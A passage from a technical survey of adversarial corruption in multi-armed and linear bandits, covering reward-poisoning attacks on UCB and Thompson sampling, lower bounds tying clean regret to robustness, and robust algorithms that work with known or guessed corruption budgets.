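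Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that the adversary does not need to know the learner's algorithm either. Their adversary keeps its own averages of the true rewards. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, the adversary subtracts from the reward a cautious upper estimate of that arm's advantage over the target. If the algorithm has logarithmic regret with high probability, the attack succeeds with high probability using total corruption of order log T. The total stays small because the low-regret guarantee limits how often the learner tries arms that seem inferior. In their simulations, this attack used slightly more corruption than Jun and colleagues' attack when the learner ran ε-greedy, and much more when it ran UCB.

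They also consider an adversary that edits stored data. A news site might log clicks all day and update its algorithm at night, so the adversary could change the whole log at once. In a thousand simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, every attack on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling succeeded. (Thompson sampling draws a random plausible value for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw.) Measured by the root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the size of the rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

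LinUCB, a standard version of UCB for linear bandits, has the same weakness. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) cites a result of Garcelon and colleagues that LinUCB suffers linear regret under a corruption budget of order log T. One attack replaces the rewards of the chosen arms with random noise, so the best arm no longer looks best.

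### The cheapest attack, and the need for unbounded rewards

Zuo (2020) found in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* that a corruption budget of √(log T), up to smaller factors, is enough to ruin UCB and Thompson sampling. An earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), has the simplest form of the attack. If the adversary knows T, it waits for the first play of each non-target arm and lowers that one reward by slightly more than the largest bonus the arm can ever have, which is of order σ√(log T). UCB then almost certainly never plays the arm again.

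An adversary that does not know T cannot tell how large that one push should be. Zuo's adversary therefore makes the required gap between the two averages grow exponentially with the number of times the learner has played the arm. After about ½·log log T plays, the gap exceeds any bonus that can arise by round T, because e^(½·log log T) = √(log T). For a million rounds, that is at most two plays.

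A matching lower bound shows that ruining UCB can't take much less corruption. With two arms a gap Δ apart, if the adversary's total corruption is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB still plays the better arm in more than 1/26 of the rounds. A similar bound holds for Thompson sampling. Against ε-greedy, the adversary needs total corruption of order log T, because random exploration makes the learner play the better arm about log T times regardless of past rewards, and the adversary has to corrupt the rewards from those plays.

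In simulations with a million rounds, a gap of 1 and noise σ = 1, Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB used a total corruption of about 242, while Zuo's used about 16. Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling used about 20.

The √(log T) results assume that the adversary can report any number as a reward. In the worked example, a single reported reward of about −4.8 would make the algorithm rarely choose the better arm. This takes 5.7 of corruption, compared with nearly 100 when the lowest possible report is 0. A click log cannot record a reward of −4.8. Jun and colleagues state that their attacks assume no limit on the changes and that bounded rewards need a new analysis. Liu and Shroff also allow arbitrary changes.

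Bounded rewards force the adversary to use a larger budget, but UCB remains vulnerable. Suppose the adversary can report nothing below 0 and the inferior arm has mean m. If the adversary reports every reward from the better arm as 0, UCB still plays that arm about 2 ln T/m² times before dropping it. The attack then needs total corruption of order log T instead of √(log T), and the amount rises steeply as m approaches 0, the lowest possible reward. With m = 0.1 in the example, the adversary would need a budget of about 2,200. With m = 0, reporting zeros only makes the two arms look equal, and the adversary would have to keep falsifying rewards in about half of all rounds. Zuo cites a 2022 paper by Rangi and colleagues as showing that algorithms with sublinear regret remain open to attack with bounded rewards.

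### Why a deterministic learner gains nothing from a committed adversary

In all the attacks on rewards described so far, the adversary sees which arm was chosen before it acts. A committed adversary must act before seeing the arm, but this is no disadvantage against UCB, because the adversary can work out the next arm in advance.

In the worked example, the committed adversary corrupts only the rounds in which the better arm has the higher index, setting that arm's reward to 0. The total corruption is again just under 100, and the regret is again about 400,000. The adversary doesn't need to know the algorithm, because it sees the learner's probability distribution before acting, and a deterministic learner puts all the probability on one arm.

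This argument covers every deterministic algorithm, so a lower bound proved for the action-observing adversary, such as the Ω(KC) bound for K separate arms, applies to a deterministic learner whichever adversary it faces. Liu and Shroff attribute the contrast between their negative result and the robust algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues to the timing of the corruption. But the timing matters only because the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues also randomizes.

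ε-greedy shows what randomizing changes. Suppose that it explores each of the two arms with probability 1/t in round t, and that the adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 throughout the first 1,000 rounds. The learner will have tried that arm about seven or eight times and seen only zeros. It then needs about nine genuine rewards before the arm's average overtakes 0.5, and exploration supplies only about seven in the remaining 999,000 rounds. In a typical run, the learner stays on the inferior arm almost to the end. An action-observing adversary pays about 7 for this, while a committed adversary pays about 900, or 0.9 for each of the thousand rounds.

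Even 900 is small compared with a million rounds. Randomizing increases the corruption an attack needs, but exploration that decays like 1/t is too infrequent to make the learner robust. The randomized algorithms with good guarantees against a committed adversary spread their exploration far more carefully.

### The same failure by bad luck

UCB can also neglect a good arm without any adversary, if the arm's first few rewards happen to be poor. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how likely this is. They call an algorithm optimized if it attains the smallest possible logarithmic regret for a given family of reward distributions. Examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB with a tighter index.

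For optimized algorithms and most continuous reward distributions, including the normal, Fan and Glynn prove that

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The approximation concerns the power of x and ignores constants and logarithms. The average regret is of order log T, yet a regret proportional to T has a probability of about 1/T. The average of the squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T, although one might have expected (log T)².

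The proof also shows how large regret arises. About log T unusually low rewards from the best arm are enough to make the learner abandon it for good. The probability of such a streak shrinks exponentially with its length, so at length log T it is a power of T. Overrating an inferior arm would require order T unusually high rewards, since the learner would play that arm all the time and would otherwise soon see its true mean. Accordingly, Fan and Glynn find that when regret is large, the inferior arms' averages are close to their true means and the learner has underestimated the best arm.

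An adversary with a budget of order log T can produce that streak on purpose, so tuning for clean regret reduces the budget the attack needs. For rewards of 0 or 1, the simplest form of KL-UCB gives an arm pulled N times an index equal to the largest mean q for which N·d(average, q) ≤ ln T. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be distinguished from data. After N zeros the index is 1 − T^(−1/N), which falls to 0.5 when N is about 20. In the worked example, KL-UCB's clean regret is about 11 instead of 67, and the budget that ruins it is about 18 instead of nearly 100.

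An arm with mean 0.9 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ of giving twenty zeros in a row by chance. This fits Fan and Glynn's finding that regret has a lighter tail when rewards are 0 or 1. For means of 0.9 and 0.5, their formula gives a tail of about 1/x^3.3. As the gap between the means shrinks, the exponent approaches 1 and the advantage disappears.

Optimized algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions about the noise. If KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ² but the true variance is σ₀², Fan and Glynn show that the probability of regret above x is about x^(−σ²/σ₀²). When the true variance is larger than assumed, expected regret therefore grows roughly like T^(1−σ²/σ₀²). A variance twice the assumed one turns logarithmic regret into about √T. Correlation between successive rewards does similar harm. These results show that the exploration bonus leaves little margin for error, but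 they don't directly cover small corruption budgets, because a wrong variance affects every reward and would correspond to a budget proportional to T.

More exploration makes the learner more robust but increases its clean regret. If it explores 1 + b times as much, the tail of its regret distribution becomes about 1/x^(1+b), and Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm with a tail this light must play each inferior arm at least 1 + b times as often as an optimized one. Similarly, in the worked example with corruption, doubling the 2 ln T inside UCB's bonus raises the clean regret from 67 to about 133 and the corruption budget needed to ruin the algorithm from 98 to about 193, which is still a poor defence if C could be in the thousands.

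In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove that if an algorithm has logarithmic regret on every problem, its probability of linear regret shrinks only like a power of 1/T. If the learner accepts a worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithms, this probability can be as small as exp(−c√T) for some constant c, and no algorithm with that worst-case regret has a faster rate. Their algorithm achieves this rate by exploring more than UCB at the start and less towards the end. The C/N term in SE-WR's margin has a similar effect, since it is large for the first plays and shrinks faster than the ordinary bonus. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) derives the best combinations of expected regret and tail risk between these two extremes.

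A light-tailed regret distribution gives some protection against attacks like the one in the worked example, because a learner reacts to a run of zeros the same way whether an adversary inserted them or they occurred by chance. If n zeros from the better arm are enough to ruin a learner, and that arm gives a 0 with probability 0.1, then the probability of ruin on clean data is at least about 0.1ⁿ. Ruining an algorithm this way therefore takes order √T zeros if its probability of linear regret is exp(−c√T), compared with order log T for UCB. But the tail bound assumes independent genuine rewards, so it doesn't limit regret under a corruption budget C. That requires a guarantee that covers the adversary's choices directly.

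## Why must low clean regret be paid for in robustness?

Other algorithms share UCB's weakness to some degree. An algorithm with low clean regret rarely plays inferior arms, and the fewer times it plays an arm, the less corruption an adversary needs to falsify all the rewards from it. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that for any learner with clean regret at most R, where R is no larger than T/16, there is an instance on which an action-observing adversary with a budget of C = 2R can make the learner's regret proportional to T.

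### Two instances with identical observations

The proof compares two instances, each with two arms, A and B, and no random noise:

- In the clean instance, A pays 1/4 and B pays 1/8. Nobody interferes.
- In the attacked instance, A pays 1/4 and B pays 3/8, so B is the better arm. Whenever the learner plays B, the adversary lowers the reward by 1/4, and the learner sees 1/8.

The argument has four steps.

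1. In the clean instance, each play of B adds 1/8 to the regret. A learner whose regret is at most R therefore plays B at most 8R times.
2. In the attacked instance, the learner sees 1/4 from A and 1/8 from B, exactly as in the clean instance. Its choices depend only on what it sees, so it again plays B at most 8R times.
3. Each of these plays uses 1/4 of the adversary's budget, or at most 2R in total, so the adversary never runs out.
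4. The learner plays A in the other rounds, of which there are at least T − 8R, and loses 1/8 in each. Its regret is at least T/8 − R, which is at least T/16 because R ≤ T/16.

Randomizing does not help the learner, because with the same coin flips it makes the same choices in both instances. If its clean guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

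When T = 1,000,000 and R = 5,000, the learner plays B at most 40,000 times, so the adversary needs a budget of 10,000. The learner plays A at least 960,000 times, so its regret is at least 120,000, compared with 125,000 if it never played B.

Every round is a mistake in exactly one of the two instances, so the two regrets add up to T/8 (here 125,000) as long as the adversary has enough budget to falsify every play of B. The learner can shift regret from one instance to the other by playing B more or less often, but it cannot reduce the total.

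The published proof by Bogunovic et al. has a small gap. It uses a linear bandit and changes B's feature vector between the two instances, but the learner knows the feature vectors and could notice the difference. He et al. avoid this by keeping the arms fixed and changing the hidden parameter θ, which gives the same rewards.

### What a learner that knows the budget does differently

SE-WR, the elimination rule with a C/N term in its margin, shows how much knowing C helps. The table gives its approximate regret in the two instances for T = 1,000,000, at each budget it is set to handle.

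| Budget SE-WR prepares for | Regret in the clean instance | Regret in the attacked instance, C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 124,000 |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 36,000 |

When SE-WR is set to tolerate no corruption, it drops B after about 7,200 plays, and the adversary needs less than a fifth of its budget to cause this. When it is set to tolerate corruption of 10,000, it keeps both arms until the genuine rewards from B outweigh the false ones, and drops A after about 285,000 plays. That setting also makes it play B about 198,000 times in the clean instance, where B really is worse.

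A learner that knows the budget gets the better entry in each column, 900 and 36,000, while one that doesn't must choose a single row or another algorithm that compromises between them. The adversary's strength alone therefore doesn't explain the linear regret, since known-budget bounds such as Di and Gu's hold against the same adversary.

### More arms make the attack cheaper

He et al. extend the theorem to d dimensions. If an algorithm's expected clean regret is at most R on every instance, a corruption budget of order R/d is enough to make its expected regret linear in T. A higher dimension helps the adversary because the learner must divide its exploration among more arms.

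Their clean instance has d arms, each with its own coordinate. The first gives reward 1/4 and the others give 1/8. As before, the learner can play inferior arms at most 8R times on average. These plays are now spread over d − 1 arms, so at least one of those arms is played at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. The adversary only has to hide that arm, which gives 3/8 in the attacked instance, by lowering its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it.

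The guarantee applies only to the average over runs, and the learner may explore much more in some runs. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds twice its average in at most half of the runs. So in at least half of the runs, the learner plays the hidden arm at most 16R/(d − 1) times, and a budget of about 4R/(d − 1) covers these plays.

Suppose d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and R = d√T = 20,000. In the clean instance, the learner plays the 19 inferior arms at most 160,000 times in total on average, so one of them gets at most about 8,400 plays on average. In at least half of the runs, that arm gets no more than about 16,800 plays, and the adversary can falsify all of them with about 4,200 of corruption. The regret in those runs is then about 123,000, so the average over all runs is at least 61,000. If the argument ignored the dimension, the adversary would need 2R = 40,000.

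Since each arm has its own coordinate, the same proof covers the ordinary bandit with K = d arms, where a budget of order R/K is enough. For learners with the best clean rates, the ruinous budgets are then of order

- √T in a linear bandit, where R is about d√T, and
- √(T/K) with K separate arms, where R is about √(KT).

At these budgets, the corruption term (dC or KC) in the regret of a learner that knows C is about as large as the clean term. So, up to constants and logarithms, an amount of corruption that roughly doubles this learner's regret is enough to make a learner fail if it doesn't know C and achieves the best clean rate.

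### Noise, clicks and prices

Both proofs use rewards without noise, but *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* shows that the argument also works with normally distributed noise. In its clean instance, one arm has mean Δ and the others have mean 0. In the attacked instance, one of the mean-0 arms has mean 2Δ instead, and the adversary subtracts 2Δ from its reward each time the learner plays it. Subtracting a constant from a normal variable shifts its mean without changing its variance, so the learner sees rewards with exactly the clean distribution.

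The proof pairs the two instances run by run, with the same noise and the same coin flips for the learner. The observations agree until the learner has played the hidden arm more than about 2R/(Δ(d − 1)) times, and in at least half of the runs it never exceeds that number. At 2Δ per play, the total corruption is about 4R/(d − 1), as in the noiseless case, and does not depend on Δ. With a smaller gap, the learner can play an inferior arm more often for the same regret, but each play takes less corruption to falsify. The damage does shrink with the gap, since the expected regret is only about ΔT/2.

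Clicks need a slightly different attack, because each showing is recorded as either a click or no click, so the adversary can't subtract 1/4 from a reward. If B's true click rate is 3/8, the adversary can instead erase two out of every three clicks at random, which makes the rate look like 1/8. This changes the rewards by 1/4 per showing on average, the same as before, so hiding B through 40,000 showings takes about 10,000 erased clicks.

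The argument also works outside bandits. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) studies a seller who posts a price for each buyer and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The buyer's value is an unknown function of some context, and similar contexts have similar values. In the clean version, every buyer values the item at 0.5. Any price above 0.5 loses a sale worth 0.5, so a seller with clean regret R can post such prices at most 2R times. In the attacked version, every buyer values the item at 1, and the adversary turns each acceptance of a price above 0.5 into a refusal. A budget of C = 2R covers all of these changes, so the seller still charges 0.5 or less in nearly every round and loses at least 0.5 each time.

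With a one-dimensional context, this rules out any regret bound of the form √T + C·g(T) where g grows more slowly than √T. Each unit of corruption may therefore add about √T to the regret, or 1,000 over a million rounds, up to constants. In a K-armed bandit with a known budget, it adds about K.

### Which regret formulas remain possible

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to constrain the form a regret bound can take. Suppose an algorithm that does not know C has regret of order T^α + C^β for all T and C, with α between 1/2 and 1. Its clean regret, at C = 0, is of order T^α, so by the theorem an adversary with a budget of the same order can make the regret proportional to T. Substituting C = T^α into the bound gives T^α + T^(αβ). The first term is smaller than T, so the second must be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 1/α.

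For a multiplicative bound T^α·C^β, the clean regret is again of order T^α, because C is only an upper bound on the corruption and the guarantee for C = 1 therefore also covers clean data. At a budget of order T^α, the bound becomes T^(α + αβ), which reaches T only if β ≥ 1/α − 1.

| α | Clean regret and ruinous budget for T = 1,000,000, without constants | Smallest β in T^α + C^β | Smallest β in T^α·C^β |
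|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

With the best clean rate, √T, the best possible additive bound is √T + C² and the best possible multiplicative bound is C√T. Wang and colleagues have algorithms that reach both, up to logarithms and factors of K. Both bounds reach T at C = √T, but they can differ greatly at smaller C. For C = 100 and a million rounds, the additive bound is 11,000 and the multiplicative one is 100,000. When the budget is known, the bound is √T + C, or 1,100.

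The theorem only concerns budgets comparable to the clean regret, but the exponents apply to every C because T can vary. For a given C, one can choose a horizon of about C^(1/α), at which C is just large enough to ruin the learner. This argument works only if the corruption term does not depend on T. For a fixed horizon, the theorem does not limit the learner's regret at budgets well below the clean regret.

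Logarithmic clean regret is a more extreme case. At a gap of 1/8, UCB's bound of 8·log T/Δ is about 880 for a million rounds, so an attack with a budget of about 1,770 can cause regret of about 124,000. For 10¹² rounds, the bound and the budget only double, while the regret rises to about 10¹¹. A corruption term C^β needs β of at least 1.6 to cover the regret in the first case and at least 3.1 in the second. The necessary exponent keeps growing with T, so no fixed β allows a bound of the form polylog(T) + C^β, where polylog(T) stands for any power of log T. The corruption term would have to grow exponentially in some power of C.

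This rules out, against an action-observing adversary, the kind of guarantee that Gupta and colleagues' randomized algorithm achieves against a committed one.

### What the argument depends on

This tradeoff requires an adversary that sees the chosen arm. Consider a learner that plays the arm with the higher average, except in a random 4% of rounds, when it plays the other one. Its clean regret over a million rounds is about 5,000, but an action-observing adversary with a budget of 10,000 can keep the wrong arm's average higher throughout, for a total regret of about 120,000. A committed adversary can't see the learner's choice, so it has to corrupt every round. The same budget then lasts 40,000 rounds, and the learner sees only about 1,600 false rewards. Genuine rewards outweigh these by about round 80,000, and total regret is about 14,000. Hiding the better arm for all million rounds would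 take a budget of 250,000.

The learner's clean guarantee also has to cover the clean instance. A learner that knew in advance that the best arm has mean reward 3/8 would realize that something was wrong when it saw mean rewards of 1/4 and 1/8. Both papers state their theorems for guarantees that hold on all clean instances, but their proofs use the guarantee on only one, where the gap is 1/8.

An algorithm with a regret bound of √T + C² must have clean regret of order √T even when the gap is as wide as 1/8. Otherwise, a corruption budget well below √T would be enough to make its regret linear, contradicting the bound. Over a hundred million rounds, √T is 10,000, while UCB's regret bound at that gap is about 1,200. To be this robust, the algorithm therefore gives up the logarithmic rate on problems where the best arm is easy to find.

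The theorem guarantees only that every algorithm has a bad instance, and the adversary must know how far to lower the rewards. The same budget may do little harm on other instances. For example, if B really is the worse arm, an adversary that wants the learner to play B has to keep falsifying rewards for as long as the learner keeps testing A.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a learner from gaining robustness by accepting higher clean regret, but it does set a minimum for that regret. With two arms, a learner that keeps its regret below T/16 under a corruption budget C, where C is at most T/8, must have regret above C/2 in the clean instance. Over a million rounds, withstanding a budget of 10,000 requires clean regret above 5,000, and withstanding 50,000 requires clean regret above 25,000. In d dimensions, the minimum is of order dC.

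Bogunovic and colleagues suggested that a learner might remain robust beyond C = √T by accepting higher clean regret, and left the idea for future work. CW-OFUL, an algorithm by He and colleagues, achieves this when tuned to a budget of R/d, and they prove that no algorithm with clean regret R can withstand a budget of higher order than that. A learner that knows C also incurs regret of order dC from corruption, but only when C is actually that large. To be as robust without knowing C, a learner must incur that regret on clean data too.

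## Is the cost of an unknown budget really quadratic?

The cost is not quadratic for a learner that knows the horizon T. Such a learner can keep its regret at order d√T for every budget C up to about √T, the same order as if it knew C. For larger budgets it has no guarantee. The C² in the bound √T + C² is needed only when one formula has to cover every horizon or when the learner does not know how long it will play. The first algorithms to reach √T + C² do have a C² term in their analysis, but it comes from an avoidable design choice. This section assumes that the adversary observes the chosen arm.

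### Guesses that shrink as the epochs grow

Bogunovic and colleagues adapted Robust Phased Elimination to an unknown budget. The new version still drops arms after each epoch, but it replaces the C in the elimination margin with a guess Ĉₕ, where h = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the epochs and each epoch is twice as long as the one before:

Ĉₕ = min( √T/(m₀·log₂T), m₀·√d·T/2ʰ ), with m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18).

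The first expression caps Ĉₕ. A margin that allows for a corruption of Ĉₕ keeps somewhat worse arms active, which adds about d^1.5·Ĉₕ to the regret of an epoch whether or not there is any corruption. There are at most log₂T epochs, so the cap keeps the total added regret at order √(dT), no more than the clean regret.

The second expression halves each time the epoch length doubles. Early epochs need a generous guess because a little corruption there can cause a lot of regret. If the learner plays each arm N times in an epoch, a corruption of C can shift an average by C/N. When N is small, the adversary can eliminate an arm that is far better than the rest, and the learner goes without it for the remaining rounds. In a late epoch N is large, so the adversary can only eliminate an arm that is slightly better than the survivors.

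Bogunovic and colleagues call an epoch safe if the guess Ĉₕ is at least C. The margin is then at least as wide as the one a learner would use if it knew C, so the learner keeps the best arm with high probability. Once the guess drops below C, the epochs are unsafe, and the adversary may be able to make the learner eliminate the best arm.

### Where the square comes from

The numbers are easier to follow in PE-WR, the version that Wang and colleagues designed for K separate arms. It plays all remaining arms equally often within an epoch and uses the margin of SE-WR with the guess

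Ĉₕ = min( √T/K, 2^(H−h−1) ), where H = ⌈log₂T⌉ − 1.

With two arms and a million rounds, epoch h lasts 2^(h+1) rounds. The guess at the corruption is 500 in epochs 0 to 9 and 256 in epoch 10, then halves each epoch until it reaches 1 in epoch 18, which lasts almost half of the million rounds.

Suppose C = 100. The guess is still 128 in epoch 11, so the first unsafe epoch is number 12, with a guess of 64. It starts after round 8,190 and gives each arm N = 4,096 plays. The margin of two radii allows for a shift of Ĉ/N in each average, but the adversary can cause one of C/N. If the learner drops the best arm, the noise terms cancel, and the arm with the top average therefore has a true mean at most

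2(C − Ĉ)/N = 2·(100 − 64)/4,096 ≈ 0.018

below that of the best arm. That arm stays in play, because the learner measures all the others against it. So even if the adversary succeeds, the learner keeps an arm that is almost as good as the one it lost. Over the remaining 984,000 rounds the difference costs at most about 17,000.

With more than two arms, the adversary can try again in the next epoch and remove the best surviving arm. But N has doubled by then, so the bound 2C/N on the additional loss per round is half as large. The bounds for all later epochs add up to at most twice the first term.

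The cost is quadratic in C because the loss per round is proportional to C/N, and N is inversely proportional to C. The guess multiplied by the epoch length is about T/2 throughout the halving stage, so the guess falls below C in an epoch of roughly T/C rounds, when each arm has had about T/(KC) plays. Substituting this for N gives a loss of order KC²/T per round, or KC² over the horizon. For the two arms and C = 100, KC² is 20,000, close to the 17,000 above.

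PE-WR's regret is therefore of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. Robust Phased Elimination has a regret bound of √(dT·log k) + d^1.5·C·log T + C² for k arms, provided C is at most √T/(m₀·log T). Its C² term has no dimension factor because its guesses start higher by a factor of m₀√d, which delays the first unsafe epoch.

The proof for PE-WR has a gap when K is large. Wang and colleagues treat budgets above (√T)/K as trivial because, they say, the bound then exceeds T. But at C = (√T)/K, KC² is only T/K, and it does not reach T until C = √(T/K). With 100 arms and a million rounds, the proof leaves out budgets between 10 and 100.

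### A fixed guess removes the square

He et al. run CW-OFUL with a single guess C̄ for the whole horizon. The guess replaces C in the weighting threshold, which becomes α = √d/C̄ up to constants and logarithms. If C is at most C̄, corruption adds no more to the estimation error than noise does. A confidence set with twice the usual radius therefore contains the true θ, and the learner does not need to know C.

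The weighting now costs about dC̄ instead of dC, which gives two cases:

- If C ≤ C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄.
- If C > C̄, the only bound is the trivial one, of order T.

With C̄ = √T, the regret is of order d√T for every C up to √T. A learner that knew C would have regret of order d√T + dC, which is also of order d√T in this range. So when C is at most √T, not knowing the budget increases the regret by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

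This answers whether regret must exceed the clean rate when C is between T^(1/4) and about √T, which Bogunovic and colleagues had left open. Their C² term is harmless below that range because it is smaller than √T, and their lower bound rules out sublinear regret above it. For a million rounds, the range is about 32 to 1,000. At C = 300, the quadratic term is 90,000, while the fixed guess keeps the regret at about 1,000 times d.

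He et al. attribute the C² in the earlier bound to the optimal design, which Robust Phased Elimination uses to decide how often to play each arm. The shrinking guess seems a better explanation, because the version for a known budget uses the same design and has no C² term. Similarly, if the guess in PE-WR stays at its cap of √T/K in every epoch, then all epochs are safe for any C up to the cap. The part of the proof that produces KC² is then unnecessary, and the regret is of order √(KT) + √T·log T.

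The halving saves little in return. In the two-arm example, the guesses over the 19 epochs add up to about 5,500 with halving and 9,500 without it. The part of the clean regret bound due to the guesses is proportional to this sum, so halving reduces that part by less than half. Halving also introduces the KC² term, which is 500,000 at C = 500.

### Why one formula for all horizons needs C²

The threshold guarantee implies the quadratic one. If C is at most √T, the regret is of order d√T. If C is larger, T is less than C², so even the worst possible regret is at most of order C². The bound d√T + C² therefore holds for all C and T. The quadratic guarantee does not imply the threshold one, because it allows regret far above d√T for some budgets C ≤ √T.

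In a regret bound of the form √T + f(C), f(C) cannot grow more slowly than C², because the bound must also hold when T is about C². At that horizon, a budget of C is just large enough to cause linear regret, or about C². At a much longer horizon, the same budget may do no harm.

All this assumes that the learner knows T, since it sets its guess to √T. If the learner does not know the horizon, its regret can grow quadratically in C, as a derivation from Bogunovic and colleagues' lower bound shows. Suppose that the learner's clean regret after t rounds is at most c√t for every t. An adversary with budget C can pick t = (C/(2c))², where C is twice this bound. If C is at least 32c², the theorem then gives a regret of at least t/16 = C²/(64c²) by round t. Regret measured by true means never falls, so the learner cannot recover this loss in later rounds. With c = 1 and C = 1,000, the regret is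 at least about 15,600 by round 250,000.

Restarting achieves this order. The learner runs CW-OFUL in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, restarting at each one with the square root of the stage length as its guess for C. The adversary can cause large regret only in stages shorter than C², where the guess is below C, and these stages total fewer than 2C² rounds. Regret in the other stages adds up to order d√T, so total regret is of order d√T + C².

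### Buying a higher threshold

A learner that knows T can also choose a guess other than √T. With a guess C̄ above √T, CW-OFUL has clean regret R of order dC̄ and a threshold of about R/d, which is the highest order possible for that R. Each such guess therefore gives one of the best tradeoffs between clean regret and threshold. The regret bound is constant for budgets up to the threshold, and there is no guarantee beyond it. A larger guess raises the threshold, but it also raises the regret bound for budgets the smaller guess already covered.

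The table compares the resulting bounds for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension. A guess of T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

| Corruption C | Known budget, √T + C | Quadratic bound, √T + C² | Fixed guess of √T | Fixed guess of T^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | no guarantee | 2,000 | 33,000 |
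| 10,000 | 11,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 33,000 |

The quadratic bound is not meaningfully better at C = 10, because the bounds omit constants and a factor of two is too small to matter. At C = 100 it is five times worse than the fixed guess of √T. The choice between the two fixed guesses depends on how much corruption the learner expects. The larger guess has about 16 times the regret of the smaller one when C is at most 1,000, but only the larger one still works at C = 10,000, where its regret is three times that of a learner that knows C.

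High thresholds are practical only in low dimensions because every linear bandit entry grows with the dimension d. With 20 features, a threshold of T^(3/4) gives a bound of about 650,000, not far below the worst-case loss of one million.

If every inferior arm has a gap of at least Δ, He and colleagues' gap-dependent bound becomes d²/Δ + dC̄ when a guess C̄ replaces the budget. For d = 5, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, d²/Δ is 250, while a guess of √T adds about 5,000. Protection up to √T therefore leaves the order of the clean regret unchanged only when compared with the worst-case rate d√T. A learner that expects large gaps and little corruption could guess 50 and have a clean regret of about 500, but it would be protected only up to a corruption level of 50.

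### The same shape with separate arms

Wang and colleagues do not describe a frontier of this kind for K separate arms, but it follows from their results for a known budget. SE-WR with its stopping rule, run with an input budget Ĉ, has regret of order √(KT) + KĈ, up to logarithms, because the proof requires only that the actual corruption not exceed Ĉ. Setting Ĉ = √(T/K) therefore keeps the regret at order √(KT) for any corruption up to that threshold, and allowing a larger clean regret R raises the threshold to order R/K. He and colleagues' lower bound implies that no algorithm with the same clean regret can have a threshold of higher order. The threshold √(T/K) is √K times the cap that PE-WR uses.

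Wang and colleagues remark that SE-WR may have linear regret once the corruption exceeds its input. The change is abrupt on the instance behind the lower bound, where arm A gives a reward of 1/4, arm B gives 3/8, and the adversary makes B appear to give 1/8. With a million rounds and Ĉ = √(T/K) ≈ 707, SE-WR drops B after about 24,700 plays if the adversary corrupts all of them, which takes a budget of about 6,170. With a budget of 6,000, the adversary runs out shortly before SE-WR would drop B. B's true rewards then raise its estimate again, SE-WR eventually drops A, and the regret is about 10,500. With a budget of 6,200, which is only about 3% larger, SE-WR drops B for good and the regret is about 122,000, almost 12 times as large.

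The example also shows that an algorithm can withstand more corruption than its guess guarantees. SE-WR is guaranteed to withstand a budget of 707 here but withstands more than 6,000, because its margins are wide for other reasons and because the adversary must use 1/4 unit of its budget per play to hide B.

### Other algorithms with a guessed budget

The same step works for other algorithms that take C as an input if their proofs need only an upper bound on the corruption. Di and Gu's algorithm for rewards that change from round to round is an example. With a guess Ĉ in place of C, its regret for K arms is of order √(dT·log K) + dĈ, so a guess up to about √(T·log K/d) does not increase the order of the regret. That is about 680 for 20 features, 10,000 arms and a million rounds. Changing rewards therefore do not by themselves reduce how much corruption a learner can withstand without knowing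 C.

Guessing C adds more regret when click probabilities follow a logistic curve. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* confirms that its algorithm can use an upper bound on C in place of C, but the corruption term, dκC, includes a factor κ set by the flattest part of the curve. To keep this term at order d√T, the guess can be at most √T/κ. Over a million rounds with κ = 100, that limit is 10, compared with 1,000 without κ. The lower bound has no κ, so the extra regret may be avoidable.

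### Robust Phased Elimination in simulation

Bogunovic and colleagues tested Robust Phased Elimination without giving it the corruption budget. They used a linear bandit with d = 5 features, 50 arms, T = 40,000 rounds and a budget of C = 150. The baselines included LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a non-robust version of phased elimination that leaves the corruption term out of the margin.

The experiments used two kinds of attack. One reverses the sign of the mean reward, so good arms look bad and vice versa. The other reports a reward of −1 whenever the learner plays one of the top three or top five arms still in play. The adversary attacked the other algorithms from the first round. Attacking Robust Phased Elimination that early would have been a poor strategy because its early margins are so wide, so the adversary waited for the first epoch in which the guess was below 150. This makes the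 test fairer, because the attack begins where the algorithm is vulnerable in theory.

Over ten trials, all the algorithms ended with similar average regret, but the regret of Robust Phased Elimination varied much less between runs. LinUCB and Thompson sampling did well when the attack failed and badly when it succeeded. In the two worst of the ten runs, their regret was still growing linearly at the end, whereas that of Robust Phased Elimination had levelled off. The results were similar in the worst four runs of a repetition with 40 trials.

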